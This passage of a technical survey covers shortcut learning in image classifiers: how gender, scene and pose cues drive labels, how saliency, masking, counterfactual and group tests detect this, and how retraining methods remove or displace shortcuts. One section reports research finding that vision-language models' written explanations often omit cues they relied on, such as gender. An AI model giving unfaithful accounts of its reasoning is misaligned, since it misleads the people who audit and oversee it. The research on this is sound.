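None of these experiments compared pose, clothing and scene, so any ranking of the three cues is conjecture. The scene usually takes up the most space, since people fill less than a fifth of the average COCO photograph. Clothing covers most of the visible body, and a network can recognise camouflage or a reflective vest from a small patch. To use pose, a network usually has to combine the positions of joints that are far apart, and the same posture looks different from every camera angle. On both Shah's and Hermann's accounts, pose is probably the hardest of the three to learn, which would help explain why a video classifier trained on ordinary clips recognised so few mimes.

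The order could easily change. In a portrait, a jacket may take up more of the picture than the background. Earlier training matters too, because most networks learn to recognise objects or match images with captions before they see any job labels. A network first trained to find joints could use pose from the start.

Pose can also be the easy cue to learn. Bayat and colleagues mention networks that were supposed to detect COVID-19 in X-rays but relied on whether the patient was standing or lying down. Posture may change the whole image, so a network can detect it without working out how the limbs are arranged. A network might learn a raised forearm just as easily, as a single straight edge.

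How much each explanation contributes probably differs between activities and occupations. Puli's and Nagarajan's theories assume that something visible determines the label, which is true of "raising an arm" but often not of "nurse". In Selvaraju's search results, women made up 93% of the nurses and 22% of the doctors, so 93/(93 + 22) = 81% of the women were nurses, given equal numbers of each job. If a photograph showed only a woman's face, even an ideal learner trained on that data would answer "nurse", and the data would be enough to explain the mistake when she was a doctor. If the photograph also showed clothing or equipment that reliably separated the two jobs, the data alone would not explain why a network still relied on her face.

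## Which tests can show what cue a model used

A network may label a doctor "nurse" even though her stethoscope is visible. To find out whether the network relied on her face, a researcher needs a test that separates the effect of the face from that of the rest of the picture. Researchers have several tests, from heat maps to asking the model to explain its label, but each can point to the wrong cue.

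### Saliency maps

Grad-CAM, the method that Selvaraju and colleagues used on doctors and nurses, makes a saliency map for a chosen label *c*, such as "conductor". It starts from the network's last convolutional layer, whose output is a stack of small grids. Each grid, $A^k$, records where one learned feature appears in the image and how strongly. Grad-CAM calculates how much the label's score before softmax, $y^c$, would rise if the value in each cell rose slightly, then averages this over the grid's *Z* cells:

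$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

Features that push the network towards "conductor" get positive weights, and features that push it away get negative ones. The map is the weighted sum of the grids, with negative totals set to zero:

$$L^c = \max\left(0,\; \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

If a raised-arm feature has a weight of 0.5 and an asphalt feature has a weight of −0.2, a cell where the features measure 2 and 1 scores 0.5 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.8. A cell of bare road scores zero because negative scores are set to zero. Software then stretches the grid over the photograph as a heat map. The map is coarse in the VGG networks because the grid has only 14 by 14 cells.

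A map like this can suggest that the network responded to the person rather than the curtain behind them. It can't show whether pose, clothing or gender mattered, because arms, sleeves and shoulders share the same cells. The sum over *k* also hides how much each feature contributed. A cell would score 1.0 whether a tailcoat feature added 0.9 and a male-shoulders feature 0.1, or the other way round.

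Selvaraju's team tried to recover the detail by multiplying the coarse map by a finer one from a method called guided backpropagation. The combined method, Guided Grad-CAM, picks out details such as the stripes on a cat. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested both versions in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the top. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the network should change completely. Plain Grad-CAM maps did change, but the guided ones barely did. The guided maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines objects without using a trained model. So the fine detail that might separate a collar from a jaw came mostly from the photograph rather than from what the network had learned.

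Plain Grad-CAM passes that check but can still be a poor measure of bias. In *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations*, Tong and Kagal (2020) trained networks on images of doctors and nurses with different gender ratios and inspected 200 maps for each network. When all the doctors in training were men and all the nurses were women, 19% of the maps highlighted a face, head or hair. With balanced training, 16% still did. Accuracy on male nurses rose from 57.0% to 77.3% between the two, an improvement that the maps alone would barely have shown.

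Maps are even less useful when nobody knows which cue to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained networks to rely on planted shortcuts, such as a hospital tag on X-rays or a blurred background. The maps highlighted the tag when it was present, but they also did so for networks that ignored it, and they didn't reliably reveal the blur. The researchers also asked 200 people whether they would recommend various dog-breed classifiers. Participants who weren't warned about possible shortcuts didn't conclusively reject the flawed classifiers, whichever kind of explanation they saw. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown shortcuts, but it relies on a new way of scoring the methods, and a difference that shows up in a score may be too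 slight for a person to see.

### Hiding part of the image

A masking test can probe either a model or a dataset, depending on when researchers hide part of the image. Hiding the background only when testing a finished model gives a result about that model. If researchers also hide it during training, as with Meister's silhouette classifier, they are testing a new model, and the result shows how much information the visible part contains.

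Hiding parts of an image only during testing has a serious flaw, even though it seems the better way to study a particular model. The model has never seen images with holes in them. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant colour. The accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a ResNet-50 trained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information was therefore still there, and the first model's accuracy fell mainly because the images were unfamiliar to it.

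A model can also classify the mask as if it were an object. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), Jain, Salman and colleagues blacked out scattered squares in a photograph of a flatworm, and a ResNet-50 labelled it "crossword puzzle". In general, once a quarter of an image was hidden, the model's labels had little relation to what remained visible. Transformers allow a cleaner test because a researcher can leave out image patches instead of blacking them out. The transformer in the study kept its original label until much more of the image was removed, and when the label did change, the new one was usually related to the original.

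Even when the patches showing a person are left out, the positions of the missing patches could still trace a rough outline, including a raised arm. Covering the person with a rectangle hides the outline better but also hides some of the scene.

Masking one cue at a time can also miss a cue that the model uses. Suppose either a baton or a concert hall is enough for the model to answer "conductor". Hiding just one of them doesn't change the answer because the other is still visible, so both look irrelevant. Their effect shows only when both are hidden.

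Researchers also use masking to evaluate saliency maps, since deleting the regions a model relied on should affect its output most. *Saliency-R1* (2026) does this for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a vision-language model. It deletes the most highlighted 5%, 15% and 30% of pixels and measures how much less likely the model's own answer becomes. On COCO images, its maps beat the next-best method by between 2.6% and 5.5%. The model hadn't trained on images with deletions, so some of the effect may come from their unfamiliar appearance. Hooker's team avoided this by retraining after each deletion, and found that many popular methods ranked pixels no better than chance. But retraining changes the model under study, and *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that the procedure persistently favours blurry maps.

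### Crossing the cues

The most direct way to separate two cues is to vary them independently. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (Shukla, 2025) describes a hiring experiment in which academics received applications that were identical except for the name, "John" or "Jennifer", and tended to favour John. The name must therefore have caused the difference.

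The same logic works with two cues at once. In a hypothetical audit, actors in the same dark clothes hold either a conducting pose or another pose, in either a concert hall or a street. The table gives the share of photographs in each set that a model labels "conductor".

| | Concert hall | Street | Effect of the scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conducting pose | 95% | 30% | 65 points |
| Other pose | 80% | 5% | 75 points |
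| Effect of the pose | 15 points | 25 points | |

The conducting pose adds 15 points in the hall (95 − 80) and 25 in the street (30 − 5), an average of 20. The hall adds 65 points with the conducting pose (95 − 30) and 75 without it (80 − 5), an average of 70. The model uses both cues, but the scene has three and a half times the effect of the pose.

A swap test would include only the two sets where the cues disagree, 30% and 80%. It would correctly show that the model usually follows the scene, but not that the pose matters at all, because a model that ignored the pose could produce a similar pattern. Burgert and colleagues object to the original texture-and-shape swap test on similar grounds. A model may follow one cue in a conflict because it stands out more, yet still depend heavily on the other in ordinary images.

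The pose effect is 10 points smaller in the hall than in the street. The model might rely less on posture once it recognises a hall, but the difference could also be chance. With 100 separate photographs in each set, the margin of error is about 7 points on the average pose effect and 13 points on the difference between hall and street. The audit would then be good evidence that pose matters, but it would not reliably show that pose matters less in a hall.

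The sizes of the effects also depend on the pictures used. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) took the repainted images from the texture-and-shape test, made their backgrounds white and then gradually restored the background texture. A ResNet-50's preference for texture grew in proportion to the amount restored. In the conductor audit, the scene's 70-point effect would probably be larger if the person stood further from the camera. Using only one hall and one street would also be risky, because the result can depend on the particular background. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) pasted objects and animals onto many backgrounds, and for 87.5% of them found at least one background that made the model name the background's category.

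Few researchers can stage photographs in real locations such as a concert hall, so most paste people into new scenes or generate the pictures, which adds artefacts such as jagged edges and mismatched lighting. Xiao's team used a control to measure the problem. A ResNet-50 was right on 96.2% of the original photographs, 82.3% of those with the subject pasted onto a background from another photograph of the same category, and 76.3% of those with a random background. Only the 6-point difference between the last two figures clearly comes from the background's category. The other 14 points lost could come from bad cut-outs, or from losing a background that suited that particular subject.

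Some combinations don't separate the cues cleanly. Burgert's team points out that the repainted images have texture all over the background as well as on the object, which gives texture an advantage. Geirhos and colleagues also filled one object's silhouette with another object's texture, but found those results much harder to interpret.

Image generators produce smoother pictures, but when told to change one thing, they can change others too. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues, 2026) checks each edit by using software to outline the target object and count the changed pixels inside and outside it. An edit passes if more than 10% of the pixels inside the outline and fewer than 30% of those outside have changed. This check catches edits that redraw the whole scene, but it would still pass one that removes a baton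 and also alters the conductor's face, since a face usually takes up far less than 30% of a picture.

### Accuracy by group

Group evaluation needs no edited pictures. The researcher sorts ordinary test images by label and cue, such as conductors in halls and conductors in streets, and measures accuracy on each group. Suppose 90% of the test images fit the usual correlation and a model gets 98% of them right, but it gets only 40% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is

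$$0.9 \times 98\% + 0.1 \times 40\% = 92.2\%$$

which looks excellent. The worst-group accuracy, meaning the accuracy on whichever group the model handles worst, is 40%.

Tong and Kagal's most skewed network, trained on real photographs of only male doctors and female nurses, scored 79.3% on test images with the same skew. Their balanced network averaged about 75.8% on those two groups. But the skewed network scored 57.0% on male nurses, not much above the 50% expected from guessing. A developer who compared the two networks only on the skewed test would therefore have chosen the wrong one.

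The groups that matter most are usually the smallest, which makes their accuracy hard to measure. If a test set has ten conductors in streets and the model recognises four, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%. Using the lowest score among many small groups also tends to exaggerate the problem, because one will probably do badly by chance. Even a reliably low score doesn't show why the model fails on a group, since conductors in streets may also be further from the camera or wearing coats.

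### Groups that nobody has labelled

Group evaluation works only if someone thought to record the cue. Several methods therefore look for the groups automatically. According to *HiBug2* (2025), older methods cluster the images a model got wrong and then look for a description of each cluster, while newer ones tag every image with attributes and search for combinations with many errors.

Li, Hoogs and Xu (2022), in *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks*, train a second network, the discoverer, to find the groups. It takes images that share a label and splits them in two so that the classifier is much more confident in the correct label for one group than for the other. If the average confidence is $\bar P_1$ in one group and $\bar P_2$ in the other, and the groups contain $n_1$ and $n_2$ of the $n$ images, the discoverer tries to minimise

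$$-\log\left|\bar P_1 - \bar P_2\right| \;-\; \log\left(1 - \frac{|n_1 - n_2|}{n}\right)$$

The left-hand term rewards a large difference in confidence. The right-hand term penalises groups of unequal size, because otherwise the discoverer could reach a trivial solution by putting every image in one group.

Penalising uneven splits has a drawback, because the exceptions to a shortcut are usually a minority. For example, a classifier might be 98% confident on nine photographs of conductors in halls and 40% confident on a tenth taken in a street. Separating the street photograph from the rest gives a difference in mean confidence of 0.58 and a total of −log 0.58 − log 0.2 = 2.15. Grouping it with four of the hall photographs gives a difference of only 0.116 but no penalty, and the total is again 2.15, so the formula scores the correct split and the mixed one equally. In practice the discoverer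 also has to assign photographs to groups from their pixels, which may favour the split that follows something visible. The researchers acknowledge the trade-off and found that the penalty helped overall.

Someone then has to work out what the images in a group have in common. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 people groups of images from two discovery programs, asked them to describe where an object detector was failing, and tested each description on new images that matched it. People were right more often with the programs than with a random selection of errors. But different people often described the same group differently, and a description that fitted more of the images was no more likely to be correct. For example, ten errors might all show snow even though the detector succeeds on most other snowy pictures.

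Recent systems therefore test the explanations they propose. *GH-ESD* (2025) uses a language model to propose failures, a vision-language model to find matching cases, and a statistical test to check whether errors are more common in those cases. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) uses an AI agent to run experiments. The agent proposes a feature that the image model may rely on, generates or edits images to test this, and reaches a conclusion. It then checks the conclusion by generating new images with and without the feature, and starts again if the model's scores don't differ as predicted. It usually needs two to four rounds.

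This agent found that CLIP recognises teachers by classroom backgrounds. That makes sense, because teachers have no uniform. But a classroom contains desks, a whiteboard and pupils, and the agent would need further experiments to find out which of these CLIP relies on. The team also tested the agent on 130 models, each with one planted dependency, and it did better than agents that didn't recheck their conclusions. A real model, however, may combine many weak dependencies.

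### Looking inside the model

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a cue from a model's internal numbers. If a probe can predict from them whether a person is a man or a woman, the model has represented gender, but it may not have used gender to choose the label. Suppose a model summarises each image with two numbers, one for pose and one for gender, and its weights for "conductor" are 2 and 0. A probe could predict gender perfectly, yet changing the gender number wouldn't change the "conductor" score. Burgert and colleagues note a somewhat similar pattern in real networks, where shape is present in the deeper layers but doesn't consistently affect the label.

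*CUBIC* (2025) tries to address this gap by measuring both how a concept shifts the internal representation of a general label and whether the shift is towards the boundary where the classifier changes its answer. In the two-number example, gender would shift the representation, but not towards the boundary. The method needs neither labelled groups nor a list of known errors. However, the shifts are still predictions of a concept's effect, and the classifier might respond differently to a photograph containing the concept.

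Changing a model's internal numbers and checking whether its answer changes gives stronger evidence. The Harvard researchers did this when they removed the gender component from Qwen2-VL. But that component may include more than gender. If pink scrubs and female faces shift the numbers in the same direction, removing that direction removes some information about both.

### Asking the model for its reasons

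Vision-language models can explain their answers, but the explanation is more output from the same model and may not describe how it reached the answer. One model, for example, cited a smile as evidence for both "Engineer" and "Homemaker". Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) ran a more systematic test in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. They first established that a cue affected a model by comparing its accuracy when the cue pointed to the right answer and when it pointed to the wrong one. They then had GPT-4.1 judge whether the written reasoning stated that the model had used the cue.

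The models, which included Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini, fairly often reported using the background to tell water birds from land birds. None reported using gender to judge whether a celebrity had blond hair, though many mentioned the person's gender. The researchers suspect that models report using a cue when relying on it sounds reasonable. If so, stated reasons would be least informative about the cues that worry people most. For example, a model might readily report using the concert hall to recognise a conductor, but never report using a nurse's sex to recognise her occupation.

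Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering mentioned the cues that biased them more often than other models did, but they still seldom mentioned subtle visual cues, such as a thicker box around one of the options. Some models reasoned correctly towards one answer and then abruptly gave the other. This switch is a useful warning sign, though it was less common with visual cues than with hints in the text.

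Ding's team tests a model's stated reasons by asking it for an answer and an explanation, editing the evidence that the explanation cites, and asking again. In one example, a model identified a racket and cited its strings as the reason. After an editing program replaced the strings with a solid surface, the model gave the same answer and still cited the strings. The answer doesn't always have to change, because other evidence may be enough, but the new explanation must not cite something that is no longer there.

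Across 300 pictures of everyday scenes, traffic and spatial layouts, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a consistent answer and explanation after 60% of the edits, and Gemma3-27B after 44%. These figures depend partly on which language model extracts the reasons and marks the replies. When GPT-5.2 did this, Gemini's score fell to about 54%.

A failure shows that something is wrong with the explanation, but it doesn't show what. The model may never have used the strings, or it may have used them and then misread the edited picture. A pass is even weaker evidence, because this test edits only the cues named in the model's explanation. If a model stops answering "conductor" when the baton is removed, the baton probably mattered, but the model could have relied just as much on the man's tailcoat and gender, even if its explanation included neither.

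## Whether retraining removes a shortcut or replaces it with another

If a test shows that a network labels doctors by their faces, engineers can retrain it by changing the training images, the penalty, the final layer or the saliency maps. Most of these changes reduce the network's reliance on the cue they target. But photographs usually contain several shortcuts, and a network that relies less on one may rely more on another.

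### Balancing the data

The simplest remedy is to add training images that break the pattern, as Selvaraju's team did with male nurses and female doctors, but this doesn't always work. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (2018), Wang, Zhao and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to recognize activities in imSitu photographs. They then trained a second network, the attacker, to predict each person's gender from the first network's activity scores alone. The share of correct predictions is the *leakage*, which would be 50% for random guessing.

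Some leakage is unavoidable, because if more women than men cook in the photographs, even perfect labels reveal something about gender. The team therefore also measured leakage from the true labels, after randomly changing enough of them to match the network's accuracy *a*. The difference is the amplification:

$$\Delta = \lambda_{\text{model}}(a) - \lambda_{\text{data}}(a)$$

The researchers repeated the experiment on a subset with equal numbers of men and women for every activity. F1 measures accuracy and penalises both wrong labels and missed ones.

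| imSitu training set | Images | Leakage from the network (%) | Leakage from equally inaccurate labels (%) | Amplification (points) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 24,301 | 76.9 | 56.5 | 20.5 | 40.1 |
| Balanced by gender | 14,684 | 74.8 | 53.2 | 21.6 | 33.9 |

Balancing removed 40% of the team's images and reduced accuracy, and amplification didn't fall. The team's explanation is that features can't be balanced if nobody has labelled them. Suppose children often appear in photographs of cooking, and appear more often with women than with men in the collection as a whole. A network that associates children with cooking will then be more likely to predict "cooking" for women, even if half the cooks are men.

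The amplification figures may overstate the number of wrong labels. The attacker received the network's full list of scores, but only labels in the comparison. A network could correctly label a man and a woman "cooking" and still give the man a slightly higher score for "repairing", which would help the attacker without changing either label.

### Removing gender from the network's features

Wang and colleagues also tried to remove gender information during training. They attached a *critic*, a small network that tries to guess gender from the main network's internal numbers. The critic learns to lower its own penalty, $L_{\text{critic}}$, while the main network learns to lower

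$$L_{\text{activity}} - \lambda L_{\text{critic}}$$

Because of the minus sign, the main network's total falls when the critic's penalty rises. If the critic assigns 90% probability to the correct gender, its penalty is 0.11. If the main network's features change so that the critic can do no better than 50% for each gender, the penalty rises to 0.69. With λ = 1, this lowers the main network's total by 0.58, so training favors the change unless it raises the activity penalty by more than that.

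With the critic attached to the last convolutional layer, amplification on imSitu fell from 20.5 to 6.6 points, while F1 fell only from 40.1% to 37.9%. Covering people with black boxes reduced amplification less, to 10.1, and cut F1 to 22.8%. Blacking out only faces left amplification at 19.8, so most of the gender information must have been elsewhere in the image. This fits Meister's finding that an adversarial method deleted mostly scenery.

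If 93% of the nurses in the training set are women, a nurse's uniform also predicts gender, so the critic will push the network to discard it even though it helps identify nurses. Balancing the data first should help. When Wang's team combined balancing with the critic, amplification fell to 4.6 points, but F1 was only 30.4%, partly because the balanced set is smaller.

### Training for the worst group

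Ordinary training minimises the average penalty, so a rare group has little influence. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, instead minimised the penalty of whichever group has the highest:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; \text{average loss}_g(\theta)$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights and *g* for a group, such as male nurses. In practice, the algorithm gives each group an importance $q_g$, raises it when the group's penalty is high, and rescales so that the total is one:

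$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\, e^{\eta \ell_g}}{\sum_h q_h\, e^{\eta \ell_h}}$$

where $\ell_g$ is the group's penalty and η is a step size. Suppose four groups start with equal importance, η is 1, and the network gives the correct label the same share for everyone in a group.

| Group | Share given to the correct label | Penalty, $\ell_g$ | Old importance | Old importance × $e^{\ell_g}$ | New importance |
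|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurses | 90% | 0.11 | 25% | 0.28 | 11% |
| Male doctors | 80% | 0.22 | 25% | 0.31 | 13% |
| Female doctors | 40% | 0.92 | 25% | 0.63 | 25% |
| Male nurses | 20% | 1.61 | 25% | 1.25 | 51% |

The network's weights then move in the direction that lowers the penalties, with each group counting in proportion to its new importance. Male nurses account for half of this step. In ordinary training on Selvaraju's search results they would have accounted for 3.5%, their share of the images. (The published algorithm updates one randomly chosen group at a time, and a smaller η would make the change more gradual.)

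Group-robust training with standard settings at first failed on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which the task is to recognise blond hair and gender is the shortcut. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training portraits show blond men. Worst-group accuracy was 41.1% with both ordinary and group-robust training. The networks had fitted the training images almost perfectly, so the training loss was close to zero for every group and there was no worst group left to improve. Sagawa's team then added a strong penalty on large weights, which stopped the networks from memorising the exceptions. With this penalty, worst-group accuracy was 86.7% for group-robust training and 37.8% for ordinary training.

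### Finding the exceptions without group labels

Group-robust training requires someone to record the cue for every training image. Just Train Twice (JTT) avoids this by training a first network briefly and collecting the images it gets wrong. If the network has learned the shortcut by then, many of these will be images where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. A second network trains on the same data with those images counted many times. *Debiasing CLIP* (2025), which adapts JTT to CLIP, counts them 90 or 100 times.

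An image can also be hard because its label is wrong. If an annotator has labelled a hospital porter "nurse", the first network may well predict a different label, and the second will then train on the false label 100 times. This could be a serious problem for occupations, where the label is often an annotator's guess.

JTT still needs some group labels, since its developers used a smaller labelled set to choose its settings. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, point out that virtually all methods in this field do the same, and suggest training on those labelled images instead.

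### Retraining only the final layer

Their own method starts with an ordinarily trained network, discards the final layer and trains a new one on a small set of images in which every group is equally common. The earlier layers stay the same.

Retraining only the final layer can work only if the earlier layers already contain the right information. Suppose they reduce each photograph to two numbers, one for clothing and one for apparent gender, where positive values point to "doctor" and negative ones to "nurse". A woman in a doctor's coat might be (+1, −1). If the old final layer has weights of 1 and 2, her score is 1 − 2 = −1, and the network labels her a nurse. In a balanced set of images, gender doesn't predict the job, so a new final layer trained on the same two numbers might learn weights of 2 and 0. Her score would then be +2, and the network would label her a doctor.

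Kirichenko's team found evidence of this in real networks. They trained a ResNet-50 on a version of Waterbirds in which every water bird was on water and every land bird on land. Its worst-group accuracy on ordinary test images was 38.4%. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, it rose to 94%, about the same as for a network trained on balanced data. The network could recognise the birds, but the background usually had more influence on its answers.

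| Method | Waterbirds, worst group (%) | Waterbirds, average (%) | CelebA, worst group (%) | CelebA, average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9 | 98.1 | 46.9 | 95.3 |
| JTT | 86.7 | 93.3 | 81.1 | 88.0 |
| Group-robust training | 91.4 | 93.5 | 88.9 | 92.9 |
| New final layer | 92.9 | 94.2 | 88.3 | 91.3 |

Retraining the final layer worked about as well as group-robust training and took far less computation. All three remedies lowered average accuracy, which a network can still raise by using the shortcut.

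Retraining only the last layer can't supply features that the earlier layers never learned. Kirichenko's team tried it on an ImageNet network, using the repainted photographs from the texture experiments. The network's shape bias rose from 21.4% to 34.0%, but training the whole network on those photographs had raised it to 81.4%. The same limit may apply to pose. A network that has learned to recognise uniforms may not have learned useful features for how the limbs are arranged. If so, no retraining of the last layer would let it tell a conductor from a traffic officer by posture.

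### Recognising things without their usual companions

Removing context altogether would discard useful evidence. In *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* (2020), Singh, Mahajan and colleagues tried to train a network that uses context when it is present and still works without it. Their main example was skis, which appeared with a person in 2,180 of their everyday training photographs and alone in only 29.

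The method splits the network's final list of numbers into two halves. When a training image shows skis with a person, both halves contribute to the score and learn from the image. When it shows skis alone, the method replaces the second half with its recent average and freezes its weights, so only the first half learns from that image. These rare images also count for more in training. The first half therefore has to learn what skis look like by themselves, while the second can learn about the people who usually appear with them. At test time, the network uses both halves.

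Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the experiment from scratch in *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*. The table gives both teams' average precision for the 20 objects whose recognition depended most on something that often appears with them.

| Average precision (%) | Companion absent, original | Companion absent, repeat | Companion present, original | Companion present, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
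| Ordinary training | 24.5 | 23.9 | 66.2 | 65.0 |
| Split features | 28.8 | 28.1 | 66.0 | 64.8 |
| Exceptions counted ten times | 30.4 | 28.5 | 60.8 | 60.0 |
| Images with both removed | 28.4 | 29.0 | 28.7 | 59.6 |

The split gained about four points when the companion was absent and lost almost nothing when it was present. The simpler remedies gained as much when the companion was absent but lost at least five points when it was present. Even with the split, the network was still far worse at recognising objects without their companions than with them. The most striking individual result, a gain of 24.2 points for skis, is also less reliable than it looks, because Kim's team counted only nine test images of skis without a person.

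Splitting the features worked less well on other data. For clothing attributes, such as a "trapeze" cut that usually comes with stripes, giving the exceptions ten times the weight in training worked much better. Kim's team found that the split made results slightly worse for animal attributes. Singh's team left video activities to future work.

### Training the saliency map

Engineers can penalise a network when its saliency map highlights the wrong region. Singh and colleagues also tried a version of this, penalising overlap between the maps for an object and its companion. This raised average precision by 1.9 points on images where the object appeared without its companion. When Kim and colleagues used the published settings, the maps drifted far from the objects, which also avoids overlap. They had to strengthen a second penalty that kept the maps near their original positions.

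Methods of this kind are called *explanation-guided learning*. Their total penalty is

$$L_{\text{label}} + \lambda L_{\text{explanation}}$$

where the second term measures how far the network's explanation departs from a region that a person has marked as relevant. A network might lower that term by using the right evidence, or merely by producing a better-looking map.

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested whether retraining removes a shortcut or replaces it with another. They placed small pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a background matched to the garment, or a tint over the whole image. The shortcut agreed with the label in up to 95% of the training images. They then tested the networks on images with random shortcuts.

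Two of their methods penalised maps that fell outside the garment. These methods raised the average share of the map on the garment by up to 14 percentage points, but raised average accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Another method used the same outlines to cut out the garment and trained the network on both the cut-out and the full picture. It improved the maps less, but raised average accuracy by up to 4.8 points and produced the clearest shift from the shortcut to the garment. More plausible maps were therefore not a reliable sign of less shortcut use.

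The researchers trained the networks on one kind of map, which shows how sensitive the score is to small changes in each pixel. Closely related maps improved most. Maps made by covering parts of the image and measuring the change in output improved less and not as consistently. One would expect this pattern if training changed the map more than it changed the evidence the network used.

Cutting out the garment helped most with the square and the background, and less with the tint, which also colours the garment. Similarly, an engineer can mark the person as the relevant region and train on cut-outs, but a cut-out of a nurse still contains her face and hair, which the model could use as shortcuts.

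### Two shortcuts at once

Most of these experiments targeted one shortcut at a time. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), Li, Evtimov and colleagues studied two together. They built UrbanCars, a set of composite images that each show a car on a background with another object beside it. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In training, the background (such as an alley or a forest road) matches the type of car in 95% of the images, and so does the object (such as a fire hydrant or a cow). Both cues match in 90.25% of the images, and neither matches in 0.25%.

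Li's team measured how far accuracy falls when one or both cues point to the wrong answer, compared with accuracy on images in the usual proportions. The methods in the table had labels for the background, the object or both. Last Layer Ensemble is the team's own method.

| Method | Cues labelled | Accuracy, usual proportions (%) | Drop, wrong background (points) | Drop, wrong object (points) | Drop, both wrong (points) |
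|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 97.6 | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group-robust training | Background | 96.0 | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group-robust training | Object | 95.7 | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group-robust training | Both | 91.6 | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| New final layer | Background | 97.4 | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
| New final layer | Object | 97.4 | 19.1 | 8.6 | 64.9 |
| New final layer | Both | 89.7 | 10.7 | 6.9 | 45.2 |
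| Last Layer Ensemble | None | 96.7 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

Group-robust training with labels only for the background made the network rely on the background much less, but more than doubled the accuracy drop caused by a misleading object. Labelling only the object had the reverse effect. Retraining the final layer led to a milder form of the same trade-off.

When only the background is labelled, there are four groups, because urban and country cars each appear on urban and country backgrounds. In every group, the object still matches the car about 95% of the time. A network that relied only on the object would therefore have a worst-group accuracy of about 95%, so the training objective does little to discourage this shortcut.

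Retraining with only one cue labelled did not completely replace one shortcut with another, since accuracy when both cues were wrong fell by less than it did after ordinary training. Even replacing one shortcut with another can be an improvement, depending on which exceptions occur in use.

JTT had a similar difficulty, because networks learn the two shortcuts at different times. After one pass through the data, an ordinary network's answers agreed with the background 83% of the time and with the object 61%. After the second pass, both figures were a little over 70%. When JTT's first network stopped after one pass, JTT cut the background drop to 8.1 points and raised the object drop to 13.3. When it stopped after two, the background drop was 23.3 points and the object drop was 5.3. An engineer who didn't know about both shortcuts would have no way to choose between one pass and two.

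Last Layer Ensemble trains several final layers on top of the same features. One is trained on ordinary images, another on images with swapped backgrounds, and a third on images with swapped objects. A classifier estimates which kind of change a new image resembles, and its estimate determines how much weight each final layer's output gets. The method doesn't need labels for each image, but someone has to know what the shortcuts are and how to alter them.

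That knowledge can be hard to get. Researchers had used ImageNet for years before Li's team discovered that many of its training photographs of cartons have a Chinese watermark across the middle. When the team added a similar watermark to all the test photographs, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. Repainting the photographs does not remove a watermark. Last Layer Ensemble, which included watermarks among its training changes, reduced the drop from 25.4 points to 6.2.

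Some evidence suggests that retraining can help with shortcuts it didn't target. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested vision-language models on questions about images with real-world spurious correlations. Fine-tuning the models on synthetic examples improved their answers on kinds of correlation they hadn't been trained on. Perhaps varied examples teach a model to consider more of the picture, whereas a fix for one cue leaves the next most useful cue in place.

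### Large pretrained models

The older remedies still work on larger models when there is a single labelled shortcut. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) compared them on two versions of CLIP, a smaller ResNet-50 and a large transformer. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy with group-robust training was 75.1% for the ResNet-50 and 90.8% for the transformer. It was 73.2% and 89.7% with a new final layer, and 61.7% and 83.6% with JTT.

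Two shortcuts at once are harder to overcome than one, and model size alone doesn't seem to help. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 models without retraining them. The correlation between model size and accuracy, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that bigger models always do better, was 0.68 for ordinary ImageNet accuracy, 0.48 for worst-group accuracy on CelebA, and 0.05 for worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, which has two shortcuts. Two models with almost the same ImageNet accuracy, about 83%, had worst-group accuracies of 86.4% and 31.2% on UrbanCars.

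Training data mattered more. Models trained on one carefully filtered collection of about two billion images averaged 78.7% on UrbanCars, while those trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size averaged 54.1%. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the gap to filtering alone, but it may have other causes. The filtered collection had also gone through a step called dataset reinforcement, and the averages cover different model designs.

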